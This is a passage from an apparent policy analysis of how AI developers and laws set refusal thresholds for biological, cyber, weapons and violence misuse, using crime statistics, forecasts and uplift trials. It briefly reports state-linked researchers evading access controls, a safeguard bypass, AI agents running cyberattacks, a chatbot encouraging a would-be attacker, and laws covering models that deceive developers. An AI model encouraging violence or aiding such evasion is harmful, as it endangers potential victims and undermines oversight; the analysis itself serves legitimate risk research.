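One reason for the autonomy condition is that prosecutors can charge a human who directs an attack, whereas an AI agent acting alone may leave nobody obvious to charge. But prosecutors can also charge a terrorist who makes a nerve agent, and the laws still cover that case. The stricter treatment of CBRN must therefore have another reason, such as the scale of possible attacks or how much an expert answer would help an attacker.

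Those reasons are stronger for guns than for malware. A model usually adds little to what a gunman can already find out, although the exclusion for public information would remove most such advice anyway. Malware can cause billions of dollars in damage, and a capable model might supply skills the attacker lacks. The laws already have a damage floor and an exclusion for public information, so leaving out all help with human-directed cyberattacks is hard to justify by expected harm.

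A federal bill would close this part of the gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' casualty and damage figures but adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons a model must not help with. It also drops "expert-level" and covers any assistance that "is not publicly available".

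The next table shows how both definitions apply to attacks that each kill 60 people, assuming the model's help was expert-level and not publicly available.

| Attack | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| A person releases a nerve agent that the model helped make | Covered | Covered |
| A person releases malware that the model helped write | Not covered | Covered if the malware is a "cyber weapon", which the bill's definitions do not explain |
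| A person carries out a shooting that the model helped plan | Not covered | Not covered |
| An AI agent carries out a cyberattack without oversight | Covered | Covered |

### What the casualty floor leaves out

The floor applies to each incident separately. If AI help led to 1,000 extra murders in a year, each by a different person with one victim, none would come near 50 deaths. A biological attack that killed 100 people would be large enough to qualify, although a 1% yearly chance of one such attack amounts to one expected death a year, compared with 1,000 from the murders.

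The same applies to financial losses. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a successful phishing attack costs the victim $10,000, so it would take 100,000 of them to reach $1 billion. Even then, the losses would not qualify if each theft was a separate incident. The laws don't define "incident", so a state could argue that one automated campaign against a million people is a single incident. New York added the single-incident wording when it amended the RAISE Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

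Supporters of a floor can argue that police and courts already deal with murder and fraud, and that the threat of prison deters some people. Regulators also have limited staff, so if developers had to report every theft in which a chatbot played some part, officials could miss a report that warned of an epidemic. The California Legislature wanted to alert policymakers to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies.

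However, criminal law also covers biological attacks, so its existence alone can't explain why AI laws should cover only very large harms. Punishing a murderer also doesn't show whether a model is making murder more common. When thousands of cases are spread across different cities, each police force may miss the pattern, but the developer might be able to find it in its records of the conversations.

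The argument about staff is stronger, but it supports a floor for urgent reports more than a floor for all monitoring. A state could ask each large developer for a yearly estimate of how its models affect fraud and violence, which would take officials little time to read. The estimate would be rough because most offenders don't reveal what they did with a model's answer, but a sudden doubling in reported misuse would still give the state a reason to investigate.

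SB 53 already lowers its harm threshold for some dangers. A developer has to report a loss of control that injures one person and, in some circumstances, a model that deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt. Late amendments limited certain other incident categories to cases that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. California has therefore accepted that small incidents can be worth reporting when they may reveal a larger problem, but it has not applied that reasoning to people who misuse a model for ordinary crimes.

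### Federal rules and pending bills

Federal policy has been most specific about cyber risks. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to create a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above the resulting threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

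Under the order, developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

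Congress was considering stricter rules in December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, now led by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
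- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It is also the first bill to deal directly with AI systems that improve AI, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of these bills would override stronger state laws, so the state definitions would still apply. The July FRONTIER text is unusual in defining how much risk is acceptable. It treats a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to the break-even rule, but it applies to a whole model instead of one type of request. It also counts benefits of any size but leaves out smaller harms. A model could pass easily because it saved office workers time, even if it also caused many separate frauds.

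### Older law on the same dangers

US law treated the four domains differently long before chatbots existed, and it mostly controlled materials and actions rather than information. For example, nobody has to register to read or write a textbook chapter on Ebola, but a laboratory has to register with the government before it can keep the virus or other pathogens listed under the select-agent rules. The FBI also screens people who will have access to those pathogens.

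Computer misuse law, like Anthropic's usage policy, depends on authorisation. The main federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, makes it a crime to break into a computer without permission. The White House order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases under this statute in which criminals use AI.

Firearms law mainly restricts who can buy, sell or own a gun, for example by requiring licensed dealers to run background checks. People can generally explain how guns work, but federal law bans teaching someone to use a firearm for a civil disorder, and New Jersey restricts the distribution of digital files for 3D-printing guns.

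The clearest example of a law about instruction covers explosives. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), it is a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction while intending that they use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that they plan to. A chemistry teacher who explains an explosive reaction without that intention or knowledge does not break this law.

AI laws resemble the older rules in some ways. They leave ordinary advice about guns alone, and in cyber the states focus on what the model does instead of what it explains. But the older law on dangerous instruction covers explosives, and the state AI laws leave them out. Help with building a bomb like the one that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 would not normally count as help with a CBRN weapon, even though that bomb killed 168 people, more than three times the states' floor.

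The laws also treat intent differently. A court applying the explosives law considers what the teacher intended or knew. An AI developer has to assess catastrophic risks before any user has asked anything, so the state definitions rely on severity and public availability instead. Older law has no ready-made threshold for a company that answers questions from millions of strangers.

The AI laws' list of harms more likely came from the companies' own frameworks. The California Legislature described these frameworks as an existing industry practice and concluded that reporting should become mandatory and standardised. Its examples of catastrophic risk were AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which companies were already assessing. If legislators took their list largely from the industry, a company can't cite the law as independent evidence that it chose the right dangers.

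## How often each harm occurs and how bad it can be

Statistics on crime and terrorism are another way to check whether companies chose the right dangers, but the result depends on what the statistics count. A base rate is the number of times something happens, divided by the number of chances it had to happen. A city of one million people with 50 murders in a year has a base rate of 5 murders per 100,000 people a year. Discussions of AI misuse often confuse three base rates:

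- **The harm rate** is how often the harm happens in the world.
- **The attempt rate** is how often people try to cause it, including attempts that fail.
- **The malicious share** is the proportion of requests of one type that come from people who mean harm.

Only the malicious share enters the break-even formula directly, as *m*. A high harm rate doesn't imply a high malicious share. Murder is common, but so many people are innocently curious about guns that nearly everyone who asks how a rifle works is harmless.

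A very low attempt rate doesn't imply a low malicious share either. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 0.3 in every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year. If all these biologists ask an AI model the same general question about viruses, the malicious share is about 1 in 3.3 million. That is below the break-even share of 1 in a million from the earlier worked example for biology, so the company should answer. If the attempt rate stays the same and every attacker asks how to grow one particular dangerous virus, but only 1 in 100 honest biologists does, the malicious share rises to about 1 in 33,000 and the company should refuse.

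### Murder and terrorism

Righetti puts the US homicide rate at 5 to 8 per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 17,000 to 27,000 deaths in a country of 340 million. Most killers use guns, so the figure covers much of both the violence and conventional weapons domains.

Mass shootings account for a small part of the total. The deadliest one in US history, in Las Vegas in 2017, killed 60 people. A shooting of that size every month would add 720 deaths a year.

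Most terrorist attacks kill nobody. In Righetti's figures from the Global Terrorism Database, about 11% of attacks in the US and 25% in Europe caused deaths. Few terrorists try weapons more exotic than guns and bombs. A separate database lists 581 terrorist attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Of these, 130 involved biological agents, and the terrorists obtained an agent in 26 of those cases. Both the number of attempts and the success rate are uncertain, because databases may miss plots that were quietly abandoned.

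### Cybercrime

Cybercrime has by far the most recorded victims. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints in 2025. Reported losses rose 26% in a year to $20.877 billion, and fraud made up 85% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

The attacks that Anthropic's cyber classifiers focus on are a small part of reported internet crime. IC3 (2026) counted 3,611 complaints about ransomware and 3,963 about data breaches, compared with 72,984 about investment scams. It reported losses of $8.6 billion from investment scams and $435 million from data breaches. Scammers need friendly, persuasive messages more than exploits, and those messages are hard for a classifier to distinguish from honest ones.

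These totals leave out crimes that victims did not report, as CyberScoop points out. They are also far below the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues used as their worldwide estimate. The figures are compatible because the totals cover only complaints to a single American agency. But a company could make cybercrime look 24 times as costly by choosing the larger figure.

The FBI counted AI-related crimes separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Those losses were about 4% of all reported losses and averaged $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the average for all cybercrime. The true share is probably higher, because a victim often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

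Experts expect AI to make these losses grow faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted that reported losses would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid.

### The record of biological attacks

Biological attacks have killed few people so far. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee cult put salmonella on salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants. The attack, one of the case studies in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, made 751 people ill but killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the US. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with far more money than most terrorists, sprayed botulinum toxin without success. Its best-known attack used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

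Governments have done more damage with chemical and biological weapons than terrorists have. Righetti notes that Rhodesia's programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. No terrorist has ever started an epidemic, so the observed rate of that harm is zero.

The attempt rate is above zero but unknown. Public records contain about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they thought people in the US planned such incidents more than ten times a year, over 30 times the recorded rate. Police may choose not to publicise plots they stop, and US law does not require local forces to report every plot.

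### What Anthropic found on its own platform

AI developers can see attempts at misuse that never appear in police records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology, six in conventional weapons and several in cyber.

The cyber cases have clear victims. One group of criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. In another attack, the criminals broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

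Intent was also clear in most of the weapons cases. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired it. The test appears to have failed, since the group asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. A Russian team built software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, without a human decision.

In biology, one grant application proposed making the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, better at spreading and evading the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was due to take place at a military institute. Another researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help somebody create a dangerous strain. Anthropic does not assert that any of these researchers meant harm.

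Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. It describes most of them as "ordinary civilian science" and says that some had notable dual-use potential.

Outside experts could not determine the intent either. One told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that nobody knew whether the military institute's research was meant for weapons, but that the combination was concerning. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, thought they supported fears that bad actors were trying to use advanced AI covertly.

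Sometimes even the person asking may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could ask an AI model an honest question and still contribute to a weapon. To calculate *m*, a company would have to decide whether to count that scientist as malicious.

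Anthropic's cases don't show how much of the use in any domain is malicious, because the company chose them for being notable and new, and it says they aren't typical. A developer also finds more misuse where it looks harder. Anthropic has dedicated classifiers that flag suspicious conversations about biology. Individual violence isn't one of the seven areas that the September report covers, so the absence of murder plots from the report isn't evidence that people don't bring them to Claude.

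### Expected deaths from an epidemic

Researchers have no deliberate epidemics to count, so they have to rely on forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with good track records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

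Multiplying each probability by 100,000 deaths gives at least 300 expected deaths a year worldwide, or 1,500 with AI help. Among 8.2 billion people, 1,500 deaths is about 0.02 per 100,000, several hundred times lower than the American homicide rate.

The minimum is probably much too low, since an epidemic that kills 100,000 people could easily kill more. Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths, based mainly on natural epidemics. Covid-19 caused about 20 million excess deaths over three years. The next table keeps the two probabilities fixed and varies the average death toll.

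| Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year at 0.3% | Expected deaths a year at 1.5% | Deaths per 100,000 people at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 0.02 |
| 2.5 million | 7,500 | 37,500 | 0.5 |
| 20 million | 60,000 | 300,000 | 3.7 |
| 100 million | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 18 |

Even with AI help, the average epidemic would have to kill between 27 and 44 million people to match a worldwide homicide rate of 5 to 8 per 100,000. The table's death tolls are also worldwide, so comparing them with the 17,000 to 27,000 homicides in the US alone would wrongly make epidemics look deadlier than murder, even if they killed an average of only 2.5 million people.

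But a refusal policy can prevent at most the murders and epidemics that AI would add. In the experts' forecasts, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is 30,000 expected deaths a year, or about 0.4 per 100,000 people. AI would have to raise a homicide rate like America's by 5% to 7% to cause as many deaths through murder. If it doesn't, a company could reasonably worry more about epidemics even though murder kills more people. If an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, a 0.2% to 0.3% increase in murder would match the added deaths.

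The survey also gives a rough estimate of how much safeguards reduce risk. Experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The difference is at least 850 expected deaths a year. Refusals would account for only part of this reduction, because some of it would come from DNA screening.

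### How reliable the forecasts are

The 1.5% forecast was conditional on AI matching the virologists, which most participants expected to happen only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them in April 2025, so the experts' estimate of the current risk, taken literally, would be 1.5%.

A later survey produced a lower estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after participants learned that AI had helped novices less than expected in a laboratory trial. They put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

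These percentages don't imply a minimum number of deaths, because an outbreak could qualify through economic damage alone. They also include accidental laboratory leaks, which a refusal policy is less likely to prevent. Still, the estimate was no higher than the 2025 survey's, even though a broader definition should have raised it. The forecasters evidently did not believe that o3's test result had made the danger five times greater. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's.

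The medians also don't show how widely participants disagreed. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, those two figures imply 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

Righetti breaks the risk into steps. The model covers only individuals and groups of up to five people, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could make a known virus without being stopped. Multiplying this by the tiny share who would try, and by a one-in-five chance that the virus spreads widely, gives a yearly risk of such an epidemic of about 0.15%. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the number of capable people would rise to 981,000 and the yearly risk to about 1%.

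Righetti's headline estimates are 2,000 deaths a year without this help and 14,000 with it. Multiplying the central probabilities by 2.5 million deaths gives higher figures, 3,750 and about 26,000. The headline estimates appear to be medians from many simulations, while expected harm is an average, which a small chance of a very large epidemic pulls above the median. Righetti found that leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths cut the average toll from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million. Much of the case for strictness in biology therefore depends on events even rarer than those in the surveys.

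If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 52,000 deaths a year. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and mostly reached similar results, though they put the risk with AI coaching somewhat lower, at 8,000 deaths.

### Whether people overestimate bioterrorism

Sceptics doubt that many terrorists want to cause an epidemic. Most want attention for a cause, and a bomb is a much easier way to get it. A contagious virus would also kill the attacker's own supporters. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as chemical weapons and anthrax. Lone attackers tend to choose simple plots, and many make basic mistakes.

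Broader forecasts give the sceptics some support. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which both experts and forecasters considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

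Defenders of strict biology rules reply that the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about the risk of rare events, and the arithmetic supports them. If the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be 86%. At 1.5% a year, it would still be 47%. At 10% a year, it would be only 0.5%, so 50 years without one is good evidence against a risk that high, but it is too short a period to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of almost zero.

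By the same arithmetic, a record that fits a 1.5% risk fits a 0.001% risk even better, so the defenders need other evidence for a high estimate. Part of Righetti's estimate of how many people would try relies on about two cases in 30 years in which somebody with a science degree might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available. One case more or fewer would change that count by half. Sceptics are right that motivation is rare, but with so few cases nobody can tell whether it is ten times rarer or ten times more common than Righetti assumes.

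Expert surveys that group several domains together don't help to compare them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from "weapons & cyberattacks" in the next five years. This category combines hacking, autonomous weapons, explosives and biological weapons, so a company couldn't use the figure to decide which of them deserves the strictest filter.

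### Frequency, severity and strictness

Companies are strictest about biology, then cyber, and least strict about guns and ordinary violence. Biology has the lowest harm rate of these domains. Under most of the assumptions above, it also has fewer total expected deaths than violence. It ranks first only on the worst event that one attacker could plausibly cause.

Safeguards are also stricter for more severe harms within domains. In two of Anthropic's five biology cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, and toxins don't spread from person to person. For conventional weapons, Anthropic recently launched classifiers covering high-yield explosives and weapons development, so it no longer relies only on training and account enforcement.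 None of the six weapons cases in the September report was about an ordinary handgun.

Cyber is a less clear case. Recorded cyberattacks have killed very few people, and the crimes that cost victims the most are scams rather than the break-ins that the classifiers target. But a capable attacker could disable hospitals or a power grid, attempts are common, and experts consider a cyberattack one of the most likely ways for AI to cause a disaster. Frequency and severity both support some strictness in cyber, whereas the argument for strictness in biology depends almost entirely on severity.

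Under the break-even rule, that argument works only if the model's answers also make a biological attack more likely to succeed.

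## How much AI help adds to what an attacker can do

Marginal uplift is what a model's help adds to an attacker's chance of success (*u* in the break-even formula) or to the scale of the attack. To measure it, a researcher has to choose a baseline, which is the help the attacker would have had without the model.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a beginner who uses a new model has a 20% chance of writing a workable plan for some harmful task. The table gives hypothetical chances for the same beginner without that model.

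| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 19 percentage points |
| A search engine | 8% | 12 percentage points |
| A freely downloadable model | 18% | 2 percentage points |
| The same company's previous model | 20% | None |

The new model gives the same answer in every row, but its uplift ranges from 19 points to zero depending on the baseline. A company could make almost any filter look necessary or pointless by choosing which baseline to use.

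When deciding whether to refuse a single request, the most sensible baseline is the best help an attacker could realistically get after a refusal. This usually includes search engines and freely downloadable models, which no company can withdraw. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole models. Releasing a new open model adds little risk if it only offers capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

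A company's own previous model is a worse baseline, because the company could filter that model too. But it does matter for fallbacks. If Fable reroutes a biology question to the weaker Opus 5 and Opus 5 answers it, the attacker loses only the difference between the two models' answers.

Developers have not agreed on a baseline. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the baselines in use as of May 2025. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with the research and tools publicly available at the time. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's comparison includes current open-weight models. The same model could therefore be above OpenAI's threshold and below Microsoft's, even if both companies measured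 its abilities correctly.

The American state laws come close to a baseline without AI, because a rival's chatbot doesn't count as a public source.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on practical biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They spent eight weeks of summer 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters can't explain the results.

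The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three represent the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

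Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this was just short of statistically significant. Participants with AI also got the cells to grow about six days sooner.

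Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results fit a modest benefit best, but they don't rule out a small handicap or a doubling of the chance of success. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

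The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look and how to handle them.

The trial's main weakness is that few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do and which AI might make easier.

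Even with a precise ratio, how strict a filter should be depends on the attacker's chance of success without AI. Suppose a novice with only the internet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out the $100 billion biological attack from the earlier worked example. Making success 1.4 times as likely adds $4 million of expected harm per malicious asker. If each honest asker gains $10, the break-even share of malicious askers is about 1 in 400,000. If the novice's chance was only 1 in 10 million, the same ratio adds $4,000 of expected harm, and the break-even share is about 1 in 400.

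### Why a model can beat experts and barely help a novice

Anthropic found that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some biological tasks and gives operational support on others. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' result, because most of the models in their trial were at least a year older than Fable 5. A new trial might find a larger effect.

The age of the models is only part of the explanation, because models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Novices who used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.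 The experts worked without AI and had at most 30 minutes per question, so they may have scored higher with more time.

A correct written answer about a procedure doesn't give a novice the manual skill to carry it out. This is probably the main reason the two studies differ so much. Anterola and colleagues see the same pattern across the published evidence, with uplift that is large for information, substantial for design, and low and uncertain for a complete biological attack.

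The user's skill also matters. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may follow the wrong answer for days. In the written study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were helping, so the novices must have failed to use some of the models' ability. An experienced biologist might use more of it. If so, the Hong trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps a skilled attacker, which is the danger Anthropic cites when it blocks professional research questions.

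Cases of suspected misuse don't fill this gap. Anthropic regards the five biology cases it disrupted as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its access controls, not that Claude is now bringing biological threats close (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

### Differences within CBRN

Companies usually write one rule for all CBRN weapons, but a model may not help equally with all four kinds. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model at Amazon. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write attack plans. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling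 material.

One group used only the internet, another used the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as "material" if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of a measure's range, for both new and revised plans.

Only radiological weapons crossed this threshold, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. In response to the radiological result, Amazon gave the model extra training, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer crossed the threshold.

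Nobody carried out the study's plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would work. A scenario with 100 casualties is also much smaller than an epidemic, so low uplift for a lone novice doesn't show that biology is safe. But the results suggest that a company should not treat evidence about one kind of CBRN weapon as evidence about the other three.

### Attacks in cyber

In cybersecurity, researchers can observe uplift in real attacks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers connect legitimate security-testing software to cheap open models or to illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resulting agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failure and cost little to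 run on many targets. For now, they are easy to detect because they generate so much activity.

The NCSC also judged that the attacks exploit no new weaknesses, that the tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. Uplift could still be high if AI lets attackers try more targets. Suppose a criminal can break into 1 in 100 targets and has time to try 100 a month, for an average of one victim. An AI agent with the same success rate that tries 1,000 targets a month would average ten victims, which is ten times the harm.

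Anthropic concludes that individuals can now run campaigns that used to need skilled teams. This is compatible with the NCSC's claim, although it looks stronger, because the two use different baselines. An attack that is routine for an experienced criminal group can still be far beyond one person working alone.

The NCSC updated its assessment on December 1 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw for them to find. The test shows the best models' capabilities, while the November assessment describes how attackers were using the tools they had. Novel attacks may become more common if criminals get access to models this capable.

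Controlled evidence on people is more limited for hacking than for biology. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a beginner who used AI in hacking competitions and compared the beginner's results with those of people who had attempted a national challenge. It concludes that AI made the competitions easier to enter and sped up the beginner's strategy. This comparison can't show how much the beginner would have learned without AI.

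*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how AI changes the total risk in several attack scenarios, but its inputs are modelled rather than drawn from observed attacks, and some come from language models. Some of the risk estimates are lower with AI, because an AI tool can hinder an attacker.

Criminals already use open models, so when a commercial model refuses, it denies them only the help it would have added beyond those models. For some tasks that is no help at all. Much weaker models, for example, matched Fable 5 on the work that Amazon's bypass had allowed. But a better model could add a great deal to a long attack on a well-defended network.

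### What defenders gain

AI that helps attackers find software flaws also helps developers find and fix them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a speech in which NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that AI was making it possible to find and fix flaws faster than ever. As examples, he said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

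These gains came before much of the harm. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of fixes and no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was seeing that rise. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had predicted it, arguing that defenders can't yet give AI as much freedom as attackers can. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on its own servers.

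The break-even formula counts only the asker's benefit, so it understates the value of defensive work. If a programmer uses a model to find and fix a flaw in Linux, everybody who installs the update is safer. A filter that blocks searches for flaws therefore does much more harm than frustrating one programmer, and the harm is greatest for the open-source volunteers who are least likely to have trusted access.

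However, an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and many organisations are slow to install updates. Defenders' gains are a strong reason to give defenders access to capable models, but a weaker reason to give everyone the ability to run a complete attack, because a defender can usually fix a flaw without breaking into anybody's system.

### Weapons and violence

None of the trials above measures uplift for shootings, bombings with conventional explosives or individual violence, and such a trial may not exist. The available evidence is indirect. The test in which researchers posed as teenagers planning attacks had no comparison group using a search engine, so it shows what chatbots would say but not how much an attacker would have gained.

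For weapons, AI help probably adds more when the task requires more engineering. The Yemeni cell that wrote rocket guidance software with Claude got skills that few people have, whereas many people can already explain how to load a pistol. A single estimate of uplift for all "conventional weapons" would be too low for the first case and too high for the second.

Lack of knowledge rarely stops people from committing individual violence. Most adults know how to hurt somebody, but few want to. A chatbot could still make violence more likely by helping a person turn a vague fantasy into a plan with a place and a date, or by treating the plan as reasonable. DeepSeek's good wishes to a would-be attacker expressed approval, though they contained no useful information.

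Encouragement mostly changes the number of attempts rather than their chance of success. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they want to kill someone, and five of them would attempt it anyway. If the chatbot's replies raise that number to six and half of all attempts succeed, the replies cause half a death on average, even if they contain no useful information. Talking one of the original five out of it would prevent half a death on average. A flat refusal avoids encouraging people but also misses the chance to dissuade them.

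The argument that refusing adds little protection because attackers have alternatives is weaker for encouragement than for information. An attacker who is refused information will look for it elsewhere, but few people go from one chatbot to another looking for approval to commit murder. If they get approval, it comes from the chatbot they already talk to. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about mental health, where the harm probably grows with the number of users exposed to a risky model, even if a rival's model is just as bad.

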